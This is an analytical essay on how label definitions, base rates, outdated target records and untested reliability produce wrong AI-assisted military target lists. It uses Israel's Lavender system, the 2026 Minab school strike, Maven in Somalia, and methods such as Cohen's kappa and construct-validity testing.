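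This happens because nonmembers outnumber members 99 to 1, so even a small share of nonmembers is many people. The share of the list that is wrong depends on how common members are, as the table shows for the same program and population.

| Members in the population | Members listed | Others listed | Wrong share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 93 percent |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 55 percent |
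| 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 10 percent |

With 10,000 members, the technicians would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent to reduce the wrong share to 10 percent. They could also reach 10 percent without improving the program by widening the definition of a member until it covered 100,000 people, if the program recognized the new members as reliably as the old ones. The force would then have 89,000 people on its list.

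Overall accuracy is an even less useful measure. In the original example, the program correctly classifies 8,000 members and 980,100 nonmembers, or 98.8 percent of the population. A program that listed nobody would classify 99 percent correctly.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that all 10,000 members are men and half of the people wrongly listed are women. The reported check that a listed person was male would then remove 4,950 names and reduce the wrong share from 55 to 38 percent, but it would miss the 4,950 men who are wrongly listed. According to +972 Magazine, officers treated a woman on the list as a mistake by the machine. Her listing could also have helped them find errors among the men. If the program listed her because she was using a militant's old phone, it has probably listed men for the same reason, and the check would approve all of them.

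### What Lavender's 10 percent could mean

The officers who described Lavender said it was 90 percent accurate. As the last example shows, that figure could be the share of correct labels among the whole population, the people who are not members, or the people on the list. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 cross-checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions before the military approved its wide use. If the sample came from the people Lavender had marked, then 10 percent of the people on the list were marked wrongly.

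The size of the list supports reading the 10 percent error rate as a share of the people marked. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and by any estimate nearly all of them were not militants. A false-positive rate of 10 percent would have put well over 200,000 of these people on the list, but the officers said that Lavender marked 37,000 at its peak. If 10 percent of those 37,000 were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people, or about 0.16 percent of everyone in Gaza who was not a militant. Someone defending the system could quote 0.16 percent, while a critic could quote 10 percent for the same 3,700 people.

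Nobody has published the size of the sample. If the unit checked 100 names and found 10 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 6 and 17 percent, or roughly 2,000 to 6,400 people, from sampling error alone. The result also applies only to the threshold and definition in use at the time, and officers say the standard kept changing.

A change in the threshold may barely affect the list's average error rate. Suppose officers lower the threshold and add 5,000 people, each with a 60 percent chance of being a militant. About 2,000 of them would be wrongly listed. The error rate for the whole list would rise only from 10 to 14 percent, although each new person is four times as likely to be wrongly listed as a person on the old list. An official deciding whether to lower a threshold therefore needs to know the error rate among the people the change would add.

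The estimate of 3,700 also includes no specification errors, because the checkers reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas.

### Civilian deaths allowed for each rank

A person's label reportedly determined how many other people officers were allowed to kill when attacking him. Two of the officers told The Guardian that in the first weeks of the war the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for an airstrike on a low-ranking militant. For a top-ranking Hamas official it could exceed 100, and one source described separate figures for brigade and battalion commanders. The limits rose and fell during the war, and one source recalled a limit of five. Rank also influenced the choice of weapon. Officers said they usually attacked junior militants with unguided bombs that destroyed whole houses, because guided bombs were scarce and expensive.

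The IDF replied that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that it does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It said that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and that its pilots use unguided bombs with high precision.

Both accounts could be accurate if the numbers were upper limits and officers still assessed each strike separately. But one source said that in practice the requirement of proportionality "did not exist." Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that nobody can set a number for a whole category of targets and assume it will be lawful each time. Her objection is strong because the law requires comparing the expected harm with the advantage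 of a particular attack, and two men of the same rank can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. If officers had used an allowance of 15 civilian deaths for each of 37,000 names, they could have killed 555,000 civilians, about a quarter of Gaza's population. No source says that anyone intended this, and Gaza's health ministry had counted 33,000 deaths of all kinds when the report appeared in April 2024. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The arithmetic supports part of that argument, since every strike could stay within its limit while the total grew with the length of the list, but it does not show what commanders intended.

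The limits also imply a very different valuation from a strict threshold. An officer who lists only people scoring above 0.9 is acting as if wrongly listing one civilian were nine times as bad as missing one militant. If he accepts 15 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, he is acting as if missing the militant were at least 15 times as bad as a civilian's death. He could reply that a listing is not yet an attack, or that the law forbids attacking a civilian but tolerates some unintended deaths in an attack on a lawful target. The legal distinction is real, but it supports his reply only if the person listed is in fact a lawful target.

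If the listed man is not an operative, the attack brings no military advantage that could justify any deaths. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes on junior operatives, each killing the listed man and 15 civilians. If 10 percent of the men are wrongly listed, 100 of the strikes kill no operative, and they kill 1,600 civilians, including the listed men. In the earlier example, a list that was 10 percent wrong under a broad definition of "operative" was 64 percent wrong under a definition that covered only fighters. By the narrower definition, 640 of the 1,000 strikes kill no fighter, and they kill 10,240 people. Officials using the broad definition would still record 900 strikes as successful.

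## Outdated categories in target databases

A building may keep the same category in a database for decades, while a person's score can change whenever he makes a phone call. Software that proposes buildings as targets often looks up the category an analyst entered, perhaps many years ago, rather than predicting it. If the building's use has changed since then, the software still proposes it under the old category.

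### What a target record contains

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database of potential targets, which covers thousands of sites. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that each site has a "basic encyclopedia" (BE) number and that one agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number up to date. A record also has a function code for a type of facility, such as a barracks or an arms depot. The function code is a label, like "operative." Someone decided what kinds of places it covers, and an analyst then decided that a particular place was one of them.

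The code does not make a building a lawful target. Officers must still prepare the target, lawyers must review it, and a commander must approve it. But they all start from the code, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on an outdated classification will not reveal the mistake.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

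The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected sites, such as hospitals, schools, churches and mosques, and planners check proposed targets against them. An unlisted site is not automatically a lawful target, and a listed school can lose its protection if troops move in. The lists also go out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office until the Trump administration cut it back, told the Associated Press for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that people there knew the list was outdated.

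When a barracks becomes a school, someone has to update both the target record and the no-strike list. If an analyst updates only the no-strike list, the building appears on both lists, and the conflict may alert a planner. If nobody updates either, both are wrong, but there is no conflict to alert the planner.

### Giving a label an expiry date

Whether an object is a lawful target depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. A function code has no date unless the database's designers add one, so a complete label definition needs a date and a rule for when the label expires.

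Suppose a database lists 10,000 military buildings, and each year 1 percent of them change to civilian use. If nobody updates the records, about 2 percent are wrong after two years and nearly 10 percent after ten. A force that attacked 1,000 buildings using ten-year-old records would hit about 96 that were no longer military. Rechecking every record every two years would reduce that to 20 at most, but analysts would have to check 5,000 records a year.

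If a target database has no expiry rule, a building stays labelled "military" until somebody corrects the record. The risk of an outdated label then falls on people who have moved in and do not know that the record exists. An expiry rule shifts the burden to the armed force by changing the label to "unknown" after a set period, so that commanders may not use the target until analysts have spent time reviewing the record.

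The label should change to "unknown" rather than "civilian," because the passage of time doesn't show that soldiers have left. An "unknown" label at least prompts someone to ask whether they have. The legal rule for cases of doubt helps only when somebody has a doubt, and a busy officer has no reason to doubt a record that reads "naval facility."

A label's expiry period should depend on how quickly the target changes. A mobile missile launcher may leave within the hour, while a runway can stay in use for fifty years. The same choice arises with people. Under the American rule, a former fighter stays on the list until he clearly shows that he has left his group, so his label in effect has no expiry date.

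Each target record has to show the date of its evidence. An analyst who approves an entry in 2025 from a 2019 photograph has learned nothing about the six years in between. If the database stores only the review date, the record will look up to date.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces were attacking the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, which had once included the school building.

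*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN) reports that satellite images show the school and the base sharing one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that it had three public entrances, and that someone had marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. It is not clear exactly when lessons began, but a satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

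Information about the school was public, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes what an internet search would have found.

The school had ties to the Revolutionary Guard. A teachers' union representative told the Associated Press that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others came from the surrounding area. These ties did not make the school a military objective, because a school for officers' children does not contribute to military action.

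Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and school staff in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a ride, but they said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45. Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school, and the Associated Press could not establish the number.

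Counts of the dead run from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor's final count is the lowest, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks it down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimates the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which the Associated Press reports as the total, while CNN reports it as the number of children and adds 14 teachers, for a total of 182. The counts by Airwars and the prosecutor are probably the most accurate, since they nearly match and both account for the dead person by person.

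### What the military knew about the building

According to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times, the DIA's "target coding" still marked the building as a military target when the agency passed the data to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

Sources disagree about how the military had categorized the building. The Decoder reports that the military had classified it as a naval facility. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the area and did not know whether officials had confused the building with the depot. The public therefore does not know which function code the record carried, but in each account the military believed it was attacking something other than a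 school.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who prepared targets. The Decoder reports that officials also reviewed the building several times without updating its record. An official told the Associated Press that the discovery had not spread far enough among staffs and agencies, and that target developers did not know the building was a school. This suggests that the building was missing from the no-strike list, or that nobody compared that list with the target list.

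The Decoder also cites The New York Times as reporting that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from around 2019, when the wall, separate entrances and play area already existed. The age of the imagery alone would then not explain the mistake, because a careful look could have revealed the school. An officer who checks whether a building still stands at certain coordinates may not check what it is now used for.

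The databases also warned users about old records. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports CNN's finding that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software for preparing targets and appeared repeatedly.

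Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that analysts first updated records for moving targets and for sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces. Fixed facilities came later, and the analysts did not get to this facility. The order makes sense for protecting American troops, but it left the oldest information in place for buildings whose use might have changed.

The Pentagon had procedures that could have caught the mistake. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with newer information from the agency that handles satellite imagery. A formal vetting step also checks the intelligence behind a target, but the Decoder describes it as optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Just Security interprets American doctrine more strictly, as requiring officers to use current data and not simply accept an inherited code. Both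 descriptions can be correct if officers must verify the data but don't have to use the formal vetting step to do it.

Outdated maps also led to NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had supplied the location, and military planners assumed that it had verified the site. Several offices also shared responsibility for the Minab record. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff probably had the job of updating it. If that person could not tell which, an analyst who saw a mistake may not have known whom to tell.

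Nearly everything known about the record itself comes from anonymous officials, including the outdated code, the analyst's note, the warnings and the decision to bypass them. Outsiders can check the satellite images, the school's website and the video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighboring base. This evidence establishes that the building was visibly a school and makes American responsibility very likely, but it cannot show what an officer saw on his screen. The anonymous sources may also want to protect their own agencies. CNN's sources blame senior commanders, for example, while another US official told the network that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

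### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, which the DIA usually conducts, is a broader review of all relevant intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered it by early July. Sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage.

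That general submitted findings to Central Command in April. In May, the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was nearly over. In September, Khaama Press (2026), an Afghan news agency, cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's inquiry had found a series of failures, including old information that still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to keep the report private until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. As of early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released it.

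In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence." The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

Just Security had argued earlier that the strike broke the duty to verify targets, but that a war crime requires intent, and a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that. It said the conclusion might differ if someone had specifically warned commanders that the building was misclassified. CNN's later report makes this question more pressing but doesn't settle it, because the warnings it describes concerned the age of the records in general, and no source says that a commander heard about the school before the attack.

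### Whether AI was to blame

The Maven Smart System suggested and ranked targets for the opening strikes and supplied their coordinates, according to The Washington Post. It drew partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Many people therefore suspected that AI had chosen the school.

The first officials to discuss the investigation told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human mistake was more likely. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. These sources said the base was probably a "deliberate target," one that planners choose in advance from a list the military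 has built up over decades. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can compare old and new satellite images and search more public information than a team of analysts can. That is plausible if someone had set a program to check the school building for changes, such as a new fence. But the military already had advanced AI tools, and nobody has reported that any of them flagged the school.

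In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Crootof (2026) also blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, but she holds AI partly responsible. She argues that bad data leads to bad results with or without AI, but that AI produces more of them, faster, and people tend to defer to a computer's conclusion. Just Security raises the related possibility that Maven passed on the old DIA code and made it look like fresh analysis.

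According to Crust News, Bloomberg's account of the unpublished report names "an overreliance on AI" along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This description is second-hand and does not explain which tool people relied on or for what.

The accounts can be reconciled. The officials who spoke in March were mainly explaining where the wrong category came from. An analyst probably entered it before Project Maven began in 2017, since the building was part of the base until about 2015. Overreliance on AI could explain why nobody corrected it. If officers assumed that a target with precise coordinates and a high rank had already been checked, they would have had less reason to look at the building again.

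On the present evidence, AI did not cause the misclassification, but it may well have made it harder to catch. An officer working from a printed list would have found the same wrong entry. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, or more than 450 a day. Without Maven, the campaign might have been slower, which would have given analysts more time for each record.

### The definition, the record and the missed check

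The immediate fault in Minab was an outdated record. A primary school does not fit any reasonable definition of a naval facility, a factory or an arms depot, so the military misclassified the building by its own standard. One correct entry could have taken it off the target list, whereas better data would not have removed the rescue workers reportedly included in Lavender's training examples.

The label definition also lacked an automatic expiry rule. The databases reportedly displayed a warning when a record was old, but the label stayed in force and commanders could proceed, so the warning alone did not reduce the risk to the people in the building. An expiry rule would have suspended the target until an analyst had looked at a recent image. Commanders could still have been allowed to override the suspension, but only for a particular site and under their own names.

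The reporting also does not establish whether the database had one entry for the whole naval compound or a separate entry for the school building. If there was one entry, someone should have split it in two after the new wall was built, but if the school had its own, someone only had to change the code.

Updating the record would have helped only if the category depended on what people did in the building. If the category had been defined as "facility affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard," a school for the children of Guard families might have fit it even in a record corrected that morning, and the mistake would then have been a specification error. No source reports that the military used such a definition.

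If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the missed check is the hardest of these failures to excuse. Every large database has some outdated entries, and the officers could not have known in advance which ones, but they knew that many were old. A recent satellite image or an internet search would have revealed the school without the need for a spy or a dangerous flight over Iran.

Defenders of the decision could reply that the opening hours of a war are the worst time to recheck targets. The attackers want to strike before the enemy moves its missiles, and a day's delay could get people on their own side killed. This is a good argument for acting quickly against a missile launcher, but a weaker one for a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade, especially one on a list that planners had years to review. If rechecking each of the 1,000 targets suggested on the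 first day had taken one analyst an hour, the work would have occupied 125 analysts for one eight-hour shift. That is a lot to ask on the morning of an attack, but little compared with the "thousands of hours" that, according to the Israeli military, the two countries spent identifying sites beforehand.

The analysts may not have had time to recheck every record even then, so they would still have needed to set priorities. They reportedly put the greatest threats to American forces first. A force that also wanted to limit the harm from outdated labels would move a fixed site up the list if the evidence about it was old and many people lived or worked nearby. Under that rule, a ten-year-old entry for a building on a city block in Minab would have been among the first to recheck.

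## Testing whether labels are reliable and valid

Membership in an armed group is a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly the way a satellite photograph can show that a building has become a school. Labelers have to infer membership from signs. Testers can check whether the resulting label is reliable, meaning that the same case gets the same label from different people or at different times. They can also check its construct validity, which is whether it measures the construct its users think it measures. It makes sense to check reliability first, because a label that depends on who assigned it cannot consistently measure anything.

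### Written instructions

Labelers usually work from a written guide, and its default category can matter as much as its definitions. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues had 18 volunteers label ambiguous video from collections that include surveillance recordings. Their guide defined an "abnormal" event as a criminal, accidental or catastrophic incident and made everything else "normal" by default, including events that a volunteer could not make out. A military guide that defined "civilian activity" and made everything else "hostile" would label those same unclear events hostile.

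A pilot round can expose gaps in the labeling instructions. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers tested their instructions on about 50 samples, answered the labelers' questions and revised the instructions. Five people then labeled each item independently. All five chose different labels only about 1 percent of the time, so the researchers concluded that the remaining disagreements came from hard boundary cases and not from unclear instructions. This is weak evidence, because if there were five labels to choose from, people picking at random would all differ in only about 4 percent of cases.

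The right fix for disagreement between labelers depends on its cause. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which studies how people judge pairs of sentences, separates vague instructions, which a better guide can fix, from real ambiguity in the case. Two labelers may disagree about a blurry clip because one sees a rifle and the other a pipe, and only better video would help. If they disagree about a man who is plainly carrying rice to fighters, someone has to improve the definition. A form with separate boxes for what the labeler saw and which rule they applied would show which problem it is.

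Clarifying the question can be more efficient than adding labelers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when people must pick one answer although the instructions allow several, agreement scores can be an unreliable guide to which AI grader is best. In the paper's experiments, one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three on a vague one. Agreement also depends on the answer options. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that people's answers vary more on fine-grained scales than on yes-or-no questions. An army could therefore raise its agreement figures by removing "possibly hostile" from the form without making the labelers any more certain.

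### Measuring agreement

Suppose two labelers watch the same 100 drone clips and mark each one "hostile" or "not hostile." They both mark the same 20 clips hostile and the same 60 not hostile. Only the first labeler marks another 15 hostile, and only the second marks the remaining 5 hostile. They agree on 80 percent of the clips.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The first labeler calls 35 clips hostile and the second 25. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would say "hostile" for 0.35 × 0.25, or 8.75 percent, of the clips, and both would say "not hostile" for 0.65 × 0.75, or 48.75 percent. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 57.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out along with several alternatives, corrects for this:

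κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common scale classes 0.53 as "moderate," but James notes that not all researchers accept its cut-offs and recommends reporting a range with the figure. With only 100 clips, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 0.7.

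Kappa can be low even when nearly all the labels match, if one label is rare. Suppose two labelers review 100 clips. They agree that 95 are not hostile and 1 is, and each labels 2 more clips hostile that the other does not. They agree on 96 percent of the clips, but kappa is only 0.31. Researchers call this the kappa paradox and sometimes switch to other measures to avoid it. For targeting, the low kappa is a useful warning, because the labelers agreed on only one of the five clips that either of them called hostile.

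### Settling ties

With two labelers, every disagreement is a tie, so someone has to choose a rule for settling it. In the first example, the training data will have 40 hostile clips if one "hostile" vote is enough, but only 20 if the rule requires both votes. The choice of rule can therefore double the size of the category under the same definition. Under the looser rule, one of the two labelers considered half of the clips labeled hostile to be not hostile.

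Some rules for breaking ties between labels are arbitrary. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a method that combines labels from several language models and breaks ties lexicographically, in effect by alphabetical order. A targeting project that broke ties alphabetically would choose "hostile" over "not hostile," but "civilian" over "hostile."

A third labeler prevents ties between two labels but does not remove the disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave each text the label that at least two of three human coders chose. This voting raised agreement between people and language models by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The researchers caution that higher agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate labels, since a vote can override a defensible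 minority reading.

After reviewing 346 papers on labeling, Munir, Mah and colleagues object more strongly to majority votes in *The Consensus Trap* (2026). In one study they cite, changing the makeup of the group whose views counted altered 14 percent of decisions about whether content was toxic. In research they cite from conflict zones, disagreement about hate speech reached 71 percent. They want projects to preserve disagreement instead of settling it by vote.

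Advice on labeling offensive content only partly suits targeting. People can reasonably differ about what is offensive, but a commander has to apply one legal standard, and a minority reading of a clip may be wrong. The point about who does the labeling applies better. Someone who has lived in the region may recognize celebratory gunfire at a wedding, but will be outvoted if four foreign analysts mark it as hostile.

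A safer rule would give disputed clips a separate label. Technicians could leave them out of the training data, and lawyers could review them to find gaps in the definition. The law of war requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and disagreement between two trained people about a clip is good evidence of doubt.

### Reliability over time

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) concentrates on whether a measurement stays the same when nothing has changed. In one of its examples, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The paper leaves out agreement between labelers because it matters less for models that calculate scores from data. A targeting system needs both checks, since people supply its examples.

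A tester could show labelers the same clips a month apart and run the program on data from two ordinary weeks. If many of the names it listed changed between the two weeks, that would suggest a fault, unless the group itself had changed, for instance by recruiting hundreds of men.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of validity when labelers start from the same suggestion. Gutiérrez and colleagues gave each video to six people, three of whom saw a program's proposed labels first. The suggestions cut working time by 35 percent for 72 percent of the volunteers. But Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that suggestions can pull people toward the program's proposed labels, so that agreement rises while validity falls. An army could use the same design to test whether its analysts are judging the clips themselves or just approving the suggested labels.

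Independent labelers can also agree on incorrect labels. If two careful people follow a guide that defines every man with a rifle as hostile, they may reach a kappa close to 1 while mislabeling farmers who carry rifles.

### Seven forms of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach combine seven forms of construct validity from political science, education and psychology, and use them to examine computer systems that score teachers, patients and criminal defendants. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade text. The framework also fits the label "member of an armed group." Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, so testers collect evidence of how valid a label is rather than simply declaring it valid or invalid.

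Face validity means that the results look plausible. An officer who knows the area could check this by reading 50 names from the list. If they include a well-known reporter or a ten-year-old, the label lacks face validity. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that implausible results are a reason to reject a measure, but plausible results don't prove it valid. For example, a list of men aged 20 to 40 would look plausible in almost any war, even if many of them were civilians.

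A label has content validity if it covers all of what it is meant to measure and nothing else. Lawyers disagree about what counts as membership in an armed group, so the definition has to state which view it follows, such as the Red Cross test, which requires a lasting combat role, or the broader American test. Each indicator the system uses should then fit that view. Under the Red Cross test, a label based on phone contacts lacks content validity because it ignores the person's role.

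Content validity also depends on how a system combines the signs. Suppose membership requires both taking orders from the group and fighting for it. If the system simply adds up signs of each, a man with many contacts and no sign of fighting can outscore a fighter who rarely uses a phone.

To test convergent validity, researchers compare the label with a validated measure of the same construct. A captured membership roll would be useful because the group compiled it for its own purposes and without phone data. If the system lists few of the people on the roll, at least one of the two is wrong, and researchers can examine the mismatches to look for the error. But agreement is reassuring only if the two measures have different weaknesses. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two programs using arrests as evidence of crime will probably give similar scores, which hides their shared flaw. Two intelligence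 tools trained on the same file of former prisoners would have this problem.

Discriminant validity is the extent to which a label separates what it is meant to measure from things that merely accompany it. A label for fighters may also pick up their brothers, doctors and neighbors. Suppose investigators have established that 200 relatives of fighters are not members of the armed group. If the program puts 120 of them above the threshold, along with 130 of 200 confirmed fighters, it is mostly detecting family ties. Some overlap in the scores is normal, since brothers sometimes join together. The test requires confirmed civilians, and armies seldom have a list of them.

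A label has predictive validity if it predicts relevant facts that played no part in producing it. Coston and colleagues describe an American child-welfare program that estimates how likely officials are to remove a child from home. Researchers found that children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries later, which supported the claim that the scores measured harm.

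An army could store its scores in January and check in June which people its troops had captured with weapons. It would have to hide the scores from whoever recorded the captures. If forces attack the highest scorers first and then record the dead as fighters, the scores will seem to predict membership perfectly.

Hypothesis validity concerns whether the measurements support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct. It is similar to predictive validity, and Jacobs and Wallach say the line between the two is not always clear. For example, the number of active members should fall after a peace deal under which units hand in their weapons. If the number of listed "members" doubles in a week when 100,000 residents flee a city, the label is probably measuring displacement.

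Consequential validity covers what happens when people use the label. For example, scores based on pupils' test results encouraged teachers to teach to the test. If residents of a war zone learn that phoning for an ambulance can make them look like operatives, some will stop phoning, and wounded people will die at home. Hospital records and interviews could show whether this was happening. Jacobs and Wallach argue against using measurements where the consequences would compromise values people want to uphold. On this view, a label could pass the other six tests and still be unfit for use.

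### Changing only the definition

When two definitions are both defensible, testers can measure how much the choice between them changes the list of people a program recommends. They label the same examples under each definition, train a program on each set of labels, and compare the resulting lists, keeping the data, the method and the length of the list the same. Suppose each program lists 1,000 people and 600 names appear on both lists. Together the lists name 1,400 different people, so the overlap is 600/1,400, or 43 percent. If nothing else has changed, 400 people on each list are there because of the definition used.

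Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, made a similar comparison with a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained programs on the same three labels as that team, then combined the predictions using different weights. Nearly 5 percent of cases could move on or off the priority list depending on the weights. When they kept a single label and varied the program slightly, so that it still predicted that label almost as well, between 1 and a little over 2 percent of cases could move.

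The study covers one set of medical data and three labels, so its percentages can't be applied to a battlefield. But it does suggest comparing two programs trained under the same definition as a control, because retraining alone can change some names. If the two programs shared only 900 of their 1,000 names, roughly 100 of the 400 changes in the example could be due to retraining, and the definition would account for closer to 300.

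Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a case "stable" if the decision about it stays the same in every acceptable version of the program. When they selected the top 10 percent of patients, more than half were stable, and they see stability as a reason to be confident in choosing those patients. Stability is less reassuring on a target list, because two definitions can contain the same mistake, such as including the police.

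The names that differ between the lists are more informative. In the example, 800 people appear on only one of the two lists, so whether the system proposes them as targets depends on how an official words the definition. Lawyers could examine what those people have in common. If most of the 400 who appear only under the broader definition turn out to be clerks, the dispute is about whether clerks should count as targets, and officials can settle that question openly.

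Watson-Daniels and colleagues used this freedom to choose labels to find a combination that put more Black patients on the priority list. An officer under pressure to produce targets could abuse it by using the same method to find the definition that puts the most people above the threshold.

### Why the same label cannot expose its own error

Developers commonly test a program on labeled examples that they held back from training, as the SKYNET analysts did. This can reveal classification errors but not specification errors.

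Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 "operatives" in each of two towns, and 200 of the people on each list work for the same ministry. In the first town, those 200 are fighters who use the ministry as cover, and in the second they are ambulance crews. If the phone data and labels are identical in both towns, training will produce the same program and the same test score. Even if that score is 99 percent, no calculation from those data and labels can distinguish the towns, so someone has to find out what the 200 people do.

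Coston and colleagues describe the same problem in American courts. Programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime often learn from re-arrest records. Such a program can predict re-arrest accurately but crime quite inaccurately, because arrest rates differ by race even for offenses that different groups commit at similar rates. Testing it on more arrest records would not reveal this error. For the same reason, a target list could score 90 percent when tested against a broad definition of "operative" but only 36 percent against a narrow one.

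A label can be tested by comparing it with a second label from another source. Someone outside the team that wrote the definition could draw 100 names at random from the system's target list and ask lawyers to judge each case without seeing the system's score. If 40 of the 100 did not qualify as lawful targets, the same would probably be true of 30 to 50 percent of the whole list. Lawyers can be unreliable too, so two should judge each case separately. They would also need the power to order more investigation when a file contains too little information to judge.

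### Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders cannot see the lists, so they have studied who is killed in strikes. The monitoring group Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi reports that Maven's image recognition reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017, and that developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

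Airwars documented 64 strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

The rise in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike for about 19. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. With so few strikes, chance could explain the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5.

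The rules for strikes had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without new software.

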